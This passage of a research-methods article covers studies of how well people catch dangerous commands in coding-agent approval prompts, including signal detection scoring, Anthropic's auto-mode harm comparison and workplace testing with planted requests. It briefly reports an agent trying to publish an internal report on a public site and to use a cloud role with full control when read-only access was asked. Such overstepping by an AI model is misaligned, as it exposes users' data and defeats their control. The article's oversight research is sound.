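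A study that conceals its aim can't use either rule, because participants offered a bonus for catching dangerous requests will expect to see some. Many researchers pay a flat fee instead, as *Creative Persuasion* did, but then participants earn nothing extra for being careful. Researchers can compromise by promising a bonus if the finished project works and its files and accounts are intact. Developers would want the same results in their own work. The planted command never runs, so no one can lose the bonus by approving it. Researchers shouldn't reward speed unless they are studying haste.

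### Concealing the aim fairly

In *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz explain that an ethical experiment must not expose participants to any risk, but an accurate one must feel enough like a real attack for its success rate to be meaningful. Planted approval requests ease this conflict because the dangerous action exists only as text on the screen.

An ethics committee should still review any concealment before the study starts. It should see the planted commands, the cover story, the debriefing and the reasons an open study wouldn't answer the question. The ethics boards of both Harvard and MIT reviewed the study by Schechter and colleagues, who allowed themselves to deceive participants only into thinking they were less safe than they really were. Their software recorded whether someone had submitted a password, but not the password itself. When a task involved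 an account balance, participants reported only whether the number of pennies was odd or even.

An approval study can follow the same rule. It should record decisions and times without copying private files. Any web address in a planted command should belong to the researchers, in case a participant copies the command and runs it elsewhere.

Debriefing should come as soon as possible. In the University of York's *Simulated phishing exercise*, ten staff members entered their details on a fake login page and immediately saw an explanation of what had happened and why the email was suspicious. The university stored none of the details. Immediate debriefing is kind, but participants in a workplace may then warn their colleagues. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) debriefed company employees only at the end of a three-month study, which they hadn't known they were part of. The company's security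 staff explained the study by email and let them opt out, and the researchers excluded the 14 who did.

Letting people withdraw their data usually distorts the results only slightly. If 56 of 400 people catch a planted command, the rate is 14%. If 20 of those who missed it then withdraw, the rate rises to 14.7%. Researchers should report how many people withdrew so that readers can do this calculation.

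Employees need more protection than paid volunteers, because a manager might treat approving a bad command as poor performance. Before the study begins, the employer should agree in writing to receive only group results, with no group small enough to identify anyone. The researchers should keep the names, and managers shouldn't know who took part. These protections also make the results more accurate, since people who fear for their jobs will deny more requests than they normally would. For studies that last months, developers can consent in advance to occasional tests without knowing when they will come or what they will look like.

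### A model briefing

Before the session, the researchers might tell participants that the study is about how developers work with a coding agent, and that they will spend about 40 minutes adding a feature to a small project. The researchers would explain that the agent will ask permission for some of its commands, and ask participants to answer as they would on a project they were responsible for. They would add that participants can deny any command without losing pay or ending the session, and can stop at any time. They would also disclose that the software will record participants' screens and answers. Finally, they would say that they are holding back some details of the study's purpose and will explain them at the end, when participants can have their data deleted and still receive full payment.

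Afterwards, the researchers ask participants what they thought the study was about, then explain that they replaced the text of one request to see whether people would notice. They show the request, say whether it was dangerous or a harmless comparison, and confirm that the displayed command never ran. If the request was dangerous, they point out what gave it away and mention that many people miss such commands. They repeat the offer to delete participants' data, give a contact address and a deadline for anyone who changes their mind, and ask participants not to describe the test to others until the study is over.

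## Scoring and analysing the decisions

Someone who denies every request catches every danger, so a useful score also has to count the safe requests they blocked. Analysts do this by calculating sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) from the two rates:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false block rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false block rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is 1, and z(16%) is −1. Differences near the extremes count for more. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.25 to z, while going from 89% to 99% adds 1.1. The spreadsheet function NORM.S.INV calculates z.

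The formulas assume that each request seems suspicious to a person to some degree. Safe requests form one bell curve, and dangerous requests form a second curve nearer the suspicious end. The distance between the two peaks is d′. The person denies any request more suspicious than some cut-off, and c is how far that cut-off lies from the midpoint between the peaks. A person with a positive c is reluctant to deny requests, and one with a negative c denies them readily.

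The table below adds a suspicious reviewer to the two invented developers, one careful and one reflexive, who each approved 97% of their prompts.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False block rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 1.2% | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Suspicious | 90% | 40% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Reflexive | 5% | 3% | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The careful and suspicious reviewers have the same catch rate, but the suspicious one also blocks 40% of safe requests. If she became as reluctant to deny requests as the careful reviewer but no better at judging them, she would catch only about 61% of dangerous requests and still block about 11% of safe ones.

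### An estimate for Anthropic's testers

For a rough illustration, we can replace the testers' unpublished false block rate with the 3% of prompts that Anthropic says real users reject. Their catch rate was 13.6%. Since z(13.6%) is −1.10 and z(3%) is −1.88:

d′ = −1.10 + 1.88 ≈ 0.8

c = −½ (−1.10 − 1.88) ≈ 1.5

On these figures, the testers had some ability to recognise danger but were very reluctant to deny anything. More caution alone wouldn't have matched auto mode's performance, because with a d′ of 0.8 they would have had to block about two thirds of the safe commands to catch 89% of the dangerous ones.

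The 3% false block rate comes from other people doing other tasks. If the testers' real rate was 1%, their d′ was about 1.2, and if it was 10%, about 0.2. Random error in the catch rate matters much less, because with the false block rate held at 3%, it would move d′ only between about 0.7 and 0.9.

Any such estimate describes the group, not an individual tester. Each person saw one dangerous command, so their catch rate could only be 0% or 100%. That single result is weak evidence of a person's ability, since someone who would catch nine in ten such commands could still have missed this one. Even with 20 dangerous requests per person, an individual catch rate of 50% would be uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way.

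The group figure can also be lower than the sensitivity of the people in it. Suppose two people both have a d′ of 2, but one has a criterion of 0 and the other 1.5. The first catches 84% of dangers and blocks 16% of safe requests, while the second catches 31% and blocks 0.6%. Pooling their answers gives a d′ of about 1.6.

### Equal accuracy with different thresholds

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows why researchers should report c when they compare designs. Benk and Miller gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some sets contained words that suggested a theme that wasn't there. Each person judged ten sets with feedback, then ten without.

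A control group worked without AI help. The other four groups used help that the researchers had generated in advance with GPT-4 and adjusted to be right 70% of the time. Three of these groups saw the AI's recommendation by itself, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fourth could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. But the criterion was lower in all three groups that saw recommendations, by 0.19, 0.34 and 0.21, meaning these people needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Someone with a d′ of 1 and a criterion of 1.16, the baseline in Benk and Miller's model, would recognise about 25% of the themes that were present and wrongly report 5% of those that weren't. Lowering the criterion by 0.34 changes these figures to 37% and 9%. If half the sets contain the theme,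 accuracy rises only from 60% to 64%.

Benk and Miller conclude that exploring evidence without a recommendation leaves people's threshold (their criterion) about where it would be without AI. This conclusion is less certain than the shift in the other groups. The evidence-only group's criterion was 0.09 lower than the control group's, give or take about 0.12, so the true shift could be as large as the one in the group that saw only a recommendation. The evidence-only group also averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for the recommendation-only group.

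The claim that experts are equally vulnerable also needs more support. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. To test whether knowledge protects people from the AI's influence, researchers would have to compare how far the criterion shifts between people who know more and those who know less.

The experiment is relevant to approvals because an agent that asks to run a command is in effect recommending it. Two prompt designs could produce the same overall accuracy even if people miss more dangers with one and block more safe requests with the other.

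Benk and Miller draw on a 2024 paper by Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker, *Effective human oversight of AI-based systems*, which treats oversight as a signal detection problem in which the overseer has to distinguish inaccurate or unfair outputs from acceptable ones. In Benk and Miller's summary, people are effective safeguards only if they reliably detect errors, which depends partly on how much evidence they require.

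Gaube and colleagues describe three forms of effective oversight: detecting errors, taking over when a system fails, and working with it so well that the person and system together outperform either alone. d′ and c describe only error detection. They also apply to one decision at a time, while some problems, such as unfairness towards a group, may show up only across many decisions. An agent could also leak data through a series of commands that each look harmless, leaving no single request for the analyst to label as dangerous.

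Signal detection also requires known right answers. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that for many oversight decisions the true outcome is difficult or impossible to identify. When labels are disputed, d′ measures how closely participants agree with the study's designers. If 4 of 20 requests labelled dangerous are harmless, a perfect judge will deny 16 and get a catch rate of 80%.

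### Training judgment or suspicion

Psychologists have argued over a similar problem in research on misinformation. In the browser games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, players spread fake news to learn the tricks behind it. Several studies found that people rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, asked whether players had become better at recognising fake news or just more suspicious of all news. The same question applies to any game meant to train people to judge commands.

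A reanalysis of five studies in which people had rated headlines from 1 to 7 used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, which treats each point on the scale as a possible cut-off. An analyst first counts only a rating of 7 as "true" and calculates the share of true headlines and the share of fake headlines that reach it, then repeats this for 6 or above, and so on. Plotting the pairs of shares gives a curve. The area under the curve is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who separates the headlines perfectly. Unlike d′, the area doesn't rely on the bell curves for true and fake headlines being equally wide. If they aren't, d′ can change when only the criterion has moved.

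In one of the studies, 96 people played *Bad News* and 102 played Tetris. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.73 to 0.75 after *Bad News* and from 0.70 to 0.71 after Tetris, and both changes could easily be chance. But people who played *Bad News* rated both fake and true headlines as less reliable afterwards. The original analysis had left out the true headlines, so general suspicion looked like an improvement in skill.

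Across all the studies, discrimination improved by 0.17 standard deviations in the groups that played the games and 0.09 in the control groups, but the difference wasn't significant. The tendency to call headlines fake rose by 0.57 in the game groups and 0.16 in the control groups, a significant difference. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games made people more suspicious with little or no effect on discrimination. The evidence for more suspicion is stronger than the evidence against a gain in discrimination, because the 0.08 difference in discrimination is uncertain by about 0.30 either way and so is also compatible with a modest real improvement.

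The largest study, with 13,564 players, did show slightly better discrimination. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to its headlines. One of the two true headlines said that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border, a plan so widely covered that even a very suspicious player would believe the headline. The fake headlines were more ambiguous. An approval study would have the same flaw if its safe requests were all as familiar as `git status`, a command that only reports which files have changed. People who had only become more suspicious would deny more dangerous requests but hardly any more safe ones, so d′ would rise.

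Supporters of the games replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that the experiments all come from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as fake headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognise, combining more experiments won't remove it. He still says the analysis made him more inclined to think the training works.

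An earlier study of 1,002 people in India found that discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations after *Bad News*. But all of its participants saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. The critics, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, controlled for this in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* by recruiting 150 people of Indian nationality and swapping the two sets for about half of them. They found no significant change in discrimination or suspicion. They had chosen the sample size to detect an improvement of 0.30 standard deviations, so their result is evidence against a gain of 0.45 but does not rule out a much smaller one.

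The dispute isn't settled, though a small improvement in discrimination would fit most of these results. Anyone testing a training game for approvals should randomly assign some people to an unrelated game, vary which set of commands people judge before the game and which they judge after it, and include safe commands that are as ambiguous as the dangerous ones.

Researchers also can't conclude that people's judgement has improved just because the catch rate rose more than the false block rate. Suppose trainees have a d′ of 1.5, and training lowers their criterion from 1.5 to 1.0. Their catch rate rises from 23% to 40% and their false block rate from 1% to 4%, but they are no better at telling the requests apart. They may have become readier to deny, or every command may now look more suspicious to them, and their answers would be the same in either case.

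### Weighting errors by harm

d′ treats every miss alike, although deleting a scratch file matters far less than leaking a company's source code. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm, so an analysis should take severity into account.

Anthropic had a model re-grade flagged Claude Code sessions and rate their harm from 0 to 10. A 0 was a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, a 7 was damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 was irreversible harm to the whole company. Before an approval study begins, experts could rate its requests on the same scale.

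Suppose a study has ten dangerous requests, eight with a severity of 3 and two with a severity of 10. Two reviewers each catch eight of the ten, but one misses two minor requests and the other misses both severe ones.

| Scoring method | Misses two minor requests | Misses both severe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests missed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of harm missed, using the ratings as weights | 14% | 45% |
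| Share of harm missed, if each step doubles the harm | 0.8% | 97% |

The last two rows differ so much because a rating scale doesn't show how much worse a 10 is than a 3. Researchers can avoid choosing weights by reporting the catch rate at several levels of severity. Anthropic did something similar with its re-graded sessions and found more unrequested harm under manual approval than under auto mode at every level it tested.

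A single harm score also needs a penalty for each safe request blocked, perhaps based on the minutes of work the block wastes. Without this penalty, people would again score best by denying everything. Because the weights are a matter of judgment, researchers should fix them in advance and publish the unweighted rates too.

### Accounting for people, commands and repeat plays

People differ in how well they judge requests, and requests differ in how hard they are to judge, as the game's miss rates on scalex.dev show. A regression model can estimate both kinds of variation:

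z(chance of denying) = −c + d′ × danger + person + request

"Danger" is +½ for a dangerous request and −½ for a safe one. "Person" is how much more or less readily this person denies requests than average, and "request" is how much more or less readily this command is denied than average. This is a mixed-effects probit model. d′ can also vary between people if each person judges several dangerous requests, and between pairs of commands if each command has a harmless twin.

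Without the request term, the analysis would treat a study of 1,000 people and five dangerous commands as very precise. It would be precise only about those five. Suppose catch rates vary between commands with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average is 30%, and each person sees one randomly chosen dangerous command. The table shows how far the measured rate could be from the average for all commands of that kind:

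| Different dangerous commands | 250 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±14 points | ±13 points |
| 10 | ±11 points | ±10 points |
| 20 | ±8 points | ±7 points |
| 40 | ±7 points | ±5 points |

If a study has 250 people and ten commands, writing ten more commands would improve the estimate more than recruiting another 750 people, and would probably cost much less.

Repeat plays provide less information than plays by new people, because two runs by one person are more alike than two runs by different people. If everyone had played Wauters's game five times, and the correlation between runs by the same person was 0.3, his 40,000 runs would provide about as much information as 18,000 independent ones. The person term in the model accounts for this correlation, and adding the attempt number accounts for learning.

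### Scores of zero or 100%

The formula for d′ can't give a finite score when someone catches every danger or blocks no safe requests, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. A common solution, which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used for their measure of suspicion, is to add 0.5 to the number of catches and the number of false blocks, and 1 to the number of dangerous requests and the number of safe ones. A reviewer who catches 10 of 10 dangers and blocks 0 of 40 safe requests then has a catch rate of 10.5 out of 11 (95%) and a false block rate of 0.5 out of 41 (1.2%), giving a d′ of about 3.9. Analysts should apply the correction to everyone, including people whose rates aren't extreme, so that the scores are comparable.

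The correction can't produce a meaningful individual score from a single dangerous request. Suppose someone approves all 50 prompts in a session, one of which is dangerous. The corrected catch rate is 0.5 out of 2, or 25%, and the corrected false block rate is 0.5 out of 50, or 1%. The resulting d′ is about 1.7, even though the person never denied a request. In a planted-request study, researchers should combine all participants' answers before calculating d′, or use the regression model, which works with the individual answers.

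### Sample size and intervals

Estimating d′ takes more people than estimating a catch rate, because it combines the uncertainty of two rates. Suppose 600 people see a dangerous command and 30% deny it, while 300 people see its harmless twin and 6% deny it. The catch rate is uncertain by about 3.7 percentage points either way. d′ is 1.03, but could be off by about 0.25. Most of that uncertainty comes from the harmless twin, since only 18 people denied it. Showing each version to 450 people instead would reduce the uncertainty in d′ to about 0.22.

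This matters most when researchers compare two prompt designs. If one design raises the catch rate from 30% to 40% and leaves the false block rate at 6%, d′ rises by 0.27. With 900 people per design, 600 judging a dangerous command and 300 a safe one, the difference in catch rates would be significant, but the difference in d′ would have a margin of error of about 0.35. Researchers could confirm that people denied more dangerous commands, but not that they were better at telling them apart from safe ones.

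These calculations ignore variation between commands, so the real intervals would be wider. Researchers can calculate better intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples of both people and commands from the study's data, allowing repeats, and recalculating the result each time. The interval covers the middle 95% of those results. Comparisons between people and an automatic reviewer should pair each person's decision with the reviewer's decision on the same command.

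### Pre-registration

Before collecting data, researchers should publicly register their analysis plan so that they can't choose the most flattering version afterwards. The plan should specify the main outcome, labels, harm weights, sample size, regression model, correction for extreme rates and treatment of repeat plays. Researchers should also state which analyses are exploratory.

For example, Seabrooke and colleagues calculated that they needed 147 people and registered a target of 150. They also registered three reasons for excluding someone: technical problems, not completing the game, and finishing more than three standard deviations faster than average. Nobody met these criteria, but the researchers replaced four people whom the survey software had flagged as likely bots, and disclosed that this rule wasn't in the registered plan.

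Their speed rule may have been unable to exclude anyone. The average session lasted about 26 minutes, so if the standard deviation was more than about nine minutes, the cut-off would have been below zero. Testing the rules on pilot data would reveal such problems.

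## Applying the results to real workplaces

Players of "Continue? Y/N" missed about 34% of dangerous commands, while Anthropic's paid testers missed 86%. A company that wants to know how often its own developers would miss one has no good reason to pick either number, because the two studies differed in nearly everything that could affect the result:

| | Browser game | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
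| What people knew | They were looking for dangerous commands | It was an evaluation, but they didn't know of what |
| Dangerous requests | About 34% of the total | One per session |
| Other work to do | None | A coding job |
| People | Volunteers, probably mostly programmers | Paid testers |
| Kind of danger | 37 commands, from blatant to disguised | "Clearly dangerous" commands, number unpublished |
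| Cost of approving one | Lost points | No damage, and the project wasn't theirs |
| Time | 60 seconds per run | No limit reported |

Neither figure is a general human error rate. It is also impossible to tell which difference produced the gap of 52 percentage points, because the differences all occurred together. The gap may understate how differently the two groups behaved. Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, so if Anthropic's "clearly dangerous" commands were similar, the gap to explain is about 75 points.

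Testers in Anthropic's study already missed about 83% of planted commands early in a session, so fatigue doesn't explain most of the misses. However, Alex Wauters, in an update on scalex.dev, reads the result as confirming that constant prompting causes fatigue.

### What carries over to other settings

One sound study is enough to show that people can miss a danger shown on their screen, provided they would not approve it once they recognised it. Most of the game's players approved `npm run analyze` with its script on the screen, and it is unlikely that they all understood the script and thought it harmless. A company can safely assume that its own staff will sometimes make the same mistake.

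To better support claims about which kinds of danger people miss most, researchers should test several examples of each kind, then repeat the test with different people. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, show how misleading single examples can be. They analysed eight months of simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health, where each of more than 19,500 employees got one fake email a month from a set of ten.

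| Topic | Email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Staff benefits | Open enrolment | 7.6% |
| Staff benefits | Vacation policy | 30.8% |
| Workplace rules | Building evacuation | 10.3% |
| Workplace rules | Dress code | 27.7% |

Both topics average about 19%. But comparing only the enrolment and dress code emails would have made workplace rules look nearly four times as effective as benefits, while comparing only the other two emails would have made workplace rules look a third as effective.

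To show that a new prompt design helps people, researchers need to assign designs at random. Even then, the improvement may depend on conditions found in the laboratory but not in the office, such as participants' patience. Most earlier studies of phishing training found that it worked, but many used volunteers in a laboratory, and in one of these, people spent 15 minutes on the training. In a later study at a hospital, more than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and the click rate on phishing emails was only 1.7 percentage points lower among employees assigned to training than among those who got none.

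Designs that require little effort from people should therefore transfer better to real workplaces. A sentence in the prompt explaining what a script will do might still help at work, while a link to further details might not. In *Alice in Warningland*, a study of browser security warnings, Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that people clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of one common type of warning in Chrome.

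A company's catch rate is the hardest thing to infer from other people's studies. It depends on the company's staff, its agents, the commands those agents propose and which of those commands reach a person, so a company that needs the number has to measure it itself.

### Laboratory results and everyday behaviour

Akhawe and Felt counted how people responded to 25.4 million warnings during ordinary browsing in Chrome and Firefox. One type, an SSL warning, appears when the browser can't confirm that it has reached the genuine website. Firefox users continued to the site after 33% of these warnings. In two earlier laboratory studies of similar Firefox warnings, between 55% and 80% of people continued.

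The warning's wording had changed in the meantime, which may explain part of the difference. But in one of those laboratory studies, 46% of participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the lab or wanted to finish the task, and Anthropic's testers may have continued for the same reasons.

The browser data don't support correcting Anthropic's 86% by the same proportion, which would give a miss rate of 36% to 52% in everyday work. Chrome users ignored 70.2% of their SSL warnings in everyday browsing, well within the laboratory range for Firefox.

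Ignoring an SSL warning is also often the right choice, because many come from badly configured but harmless websites. Warnings about malware and phishing sites are a better comparison, since they are almost never false alarms. People ignored between 7% and 23% of those, depending on the browser and the type of warning. That is far below 86%, but these warnings fill the whole page and appear only when the browser has detected a possible danger, whereas an approval prompt looks much the same whatever the command does.

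A rate measured in real use can also depend on whether the software remembers earlier decisions. Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site, while Chrome warned again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one suspect site but visits another nine times. For the same visits, she ignores one of two warnings in Firefox (50%) and nine of ten in Chrome (90%). Two companies would have the same trouble comparing approval rates if their developers used "don't ask again" to different degrees.

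A company shouldn't assume that its engineers would do better than Anthropic's testers just because they know more about computers. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, ignored 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. But Linux users ignored fewer of Chrome's malware warnings, 13.9% compared with 23.5% for Windows users. Operating system is only a rough guide to skill, but these figures give little reason to expect experts to be more cautious.

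The hospital's phishing data also show how little we can learn about an individual from one test. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, but after eight months 56% had clicked at least once. The clicks were spread widely among employees. The average click rate across all the emails was about 12.7%, and if every employee had been equally likely to click, roughly two thirds would have clicked at least once. Some people were clearly more susceptible than others, but hundreds avoided seven emails and then clicked on the eighth. Similarly, a developer who denies one planted command may well approve the next.

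### Harm in real Claude Code sessions

Anthropic has published one comparison based on real work with approval prompts. A model re-graded flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. "Serious" here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

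These were real projects with real consequences, which neither the game nor the tester study could include. But Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it graded, so nobody outside the company can calculate the random error.

The percentages also describe flagged sessions only. In this invented example, the two modes are equally safe, and the safety systems flag every harmful session:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
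|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| **Harmful share of flagged sessions** | **6.3%** | **2.4%** |

The whole gap comes from the extra harmless sessions flagged in auto mode. Something like this could happen if auto mode sessions run longer and contain more odd-looking actions, or if an attempt that auto mode blocks is enough to trigger a flag. The bias could just as easily favour manual approval. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the total number of sessions and the number flagged in each mode.

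Users had also chosen their own mode. Auto mode had begun in March as a research preview for one type of paid plan, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*, and it wasn't yet the default. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. If users followed advice like this, the agent would have been able to reach more live databases in manual sessions, so those sessions could contain more serious harm even if users reviewed every command well. But people who chose auto mode may have given the agent longer jobs, with more chances for something to go wrong. In that case the comparison would understate auto mode's advantage.

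Under "manual approval", a person may not have seen the harmful command, either. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, such as one that allows any Python command, and checks those commands anyway. Part of the 6.3% may therefore come from commands that nobody reviewed. Those cases would still be a good reason to use auto mode, but they wouldn't measure how well people judge prompts.

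The results also depend on the grading model, which may miss the same kinds of harm as the model behind auto mode. Auto mode would then allow that harm, and the grader would leave it out of the count. These shared errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the modes. If the two modes were equally harmful and the grader found all the harm in manual sessions, it would have to miss about 62% of the harm in auto mode sessions to produce these figures. Human graders who didn't know the mode could check a sample.

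The restriction to accounts that share their data is a smaller worry for the comparison, because it applied to both groups.

A company switching to auto mode could run a much better comparison by choosing at random which teams switch first. It would compare all the sessions of the early and late teams, including those where someone changed the mode back, because excluding them would let people's choices distort the result again. Experts would then grade every flagged session and a random sample of the rest. Serious harm is rare enough that only a large company, or several together, could expect a clear answer.

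### Fewer and harder decisions

Most of the research so far has studied people who answer one prompt after another, and fewer people now work that way. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for people who had already set a different default. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans. Many users of those apps aren't programmers, so studies of developers reading commands will apply even less to them.

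People still see some requests in auto mode. Anthropic's documentation lists actions that Claude Code doesn't approve automatically in any mode, including deletions of critical folders and anything the user or their organisation has marked as always needing a prompt. People also take over after repeated blocks, and Claude sometimes asks them about a single blocked action.

If an automatic reviewer sends only the actions it blocks to a person, a much larger share of the requests that person sees could be dangerous than in a stream of ordinary prompts. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 1% are dangerous, and the reviewer blocks 89% of the dangerous ones and 0.4% of the safe ones. It would block 89 dangerous actions and about 40 safe ones, so 69% of the requests the person saw would be dangerous. If only 0.1% of the agent's actions were dangerous, the share would be 18%. The two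 blocking rates come from different Anthropic tests, so these numbers are only an illustration.

Three blocks in a row could mean that an agent keeps attempting something harmful, or that the reviewer keeps mistakenly blocking a legitimate job. A person who often sees mistaken blocks may learn to overrule the reviewer without much thought.

Workplace decisions also require more knowledge. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. Denying the request wouldn't have been enough, because the user still had to find an acceptable place for the report. In another case, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. A person asked to approve such a request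 would need to know what the role allowed.

Approval requests may be rare in auto mode. The payroll company Gusto found that auto mode blocked something in about 10% of its sessions, and Claude often recovers from a block without help. Someone who gets a request after an hour of other work has to work out what the agent was trying to do. We can learn little about that person from the tester study's 5% catch rate after 50 or more prompts, because they aren't worn down by prompts but may have lost track of the job.

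To study this kind of work, researchers could have people do something else while an agent runs in auto mode, and interrupt them two or three times in an hour to ask about an action the reviewer has blocked. Some of the blocked actions would be dangerous, and others would be safe actions blocked by mistake. Researchers would measure how often people overrule the reviewer correctly and incorrectly, and whether they look at the agent's earlier steps before answering. Half the participants could see the reviewer's reason for the block and half only the action, which would show whether the reason helps people judge the action or just makes them more likely to agree.

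Research on constant prompting still applies to people who stay in manual mode. That group may shrink, but its members could be doing some of the most consequential work, since Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### How a firm could test its own staff

Airports have long had to measure how well people spot dangers that almost never appear. Many use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test. If it was, the software shows the bag again without the added item, and the screener checks it as usual. According to *Threat Image Projection*, a page from the US Transportation Security Administration, the results help the agency assess individual officers and plan their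 training.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. The software was set to add an item to 2.9% of bags. To check whether the scores were valid, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

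Screeners who found more of the projected items also found more of the real ones. Their odds of passing a covert test rose by almost half for each standard deviation increase in their projection score. But they found a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones, perhaps because some of the images looked artificial. The scores were useful for comparing people or tracking performance over time, but they overstated how many real threats screeners would catch. A company should expect scores on planted approval requests to be useful in the same ways, but also to overstate how many real bad requests people would catch.

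It also takes many tests to judge one person. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score affects someone's job, and reaching that took an average of 214 tests. Screeners at this airport averaged 345 tests in six months, but a developer who gets one planted request a month would need more than eight years to reach 100. A company therefore shouldn't use these tests to rank its staff or decide who needs training.

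It can still learn about the group. For a company with a few hundred developers, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Get consent for occasional unannounced tests, with the same protections as in any workplace study. Ho and colleagues report that the hospital's employees knew about its phishing simulations and had an assurance that the results wouldn't affect their employment.

2. Decide which prompts to imitate. If developers use auto mode, the planted requests should resemble those that still reach them. A command that auto mode would always block without asking tests people on a decision they no longer make.

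3. Build a large collection of dangerous requests and harmless twins. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large set of items that represent the real threats. The company should also replace items regularly. Hit rates at the airport rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images.

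4. Show each developer one request at a random time, and never run the planted command. After any answer, explain that it was a test and show the agent's real command for a separate decision. On a live project this is safer than running the real command automatically, because the developer hasn't seen it yet and it could itself be dangerous.

5. Tell the security team about the schedule, so that a developer who reports a planted request doesn't set off an investigation. Count the report as a catch.

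6. Check the results occasionally against something closer to a real attack. The security team could hide hostile instructions in an isolated copy of a project, let a real agent read them, and see how developers respond to the commands it proposes. Like the covert tests at airports, this would show whether planted requests are easier to catch than real ones.

The same procedure can test a new prompt design if the company randomly assigns developers to the old or new version. The company would need about 170 people judging dangerous requests in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 35% to 50%. A smaller company could pool its results with others that use the same agent.

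### Reporting the result

Suppose a company with 360 developers runs such a test, and 240 agree to take part. An accurate summary of the invented results might read:

> Over eight weeks, 240 of the company's 360 developers each received one planted request while using a coding agent with manual approval. They had agreed to occasional tests but didn't know when to expect them. Of the 160 who saw one of 20 dangerous commands, 56 denied it (35%). Allowing for differences between people and between commands, the rate for similar developers and commands is probably between 25% and 45%. Of the 80 who saw a harmless command that looked similar, 4 denied it (5%, with a likely range of 2% to 12%). The test did not cover the 120 developers who declined to take part, or requests that reach people after an automatic reviewer has blocked something. It did not measure how often the agent proposes dangerous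 commands in real work.

This result doesn't establish that the company's developers miss 65% of attacks. Some of the 104 people who approved a dangerous command may have recognised the risk and accepted it. The company also wrote the commands itself, and a real attacker might write better or worse ones. The result doesn't show that the developers were tired, careless or badly trained either, since the test didn't vary any of those things.

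The company also can't work out from the 65% alone how many dangerous commands its developers approve. If they answer 20,000 prompts a month and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, they would approve about 13 dangerous commands a month at that rate. If 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, they would approve about one. To estimate how common dangerous prompts are, experts could label a random sample of 5,000 real ones. On average, they would find about five dangerous prompts if the rate is 1 in 1,000, and they would probably find none or one if it is 1 in 10,000.
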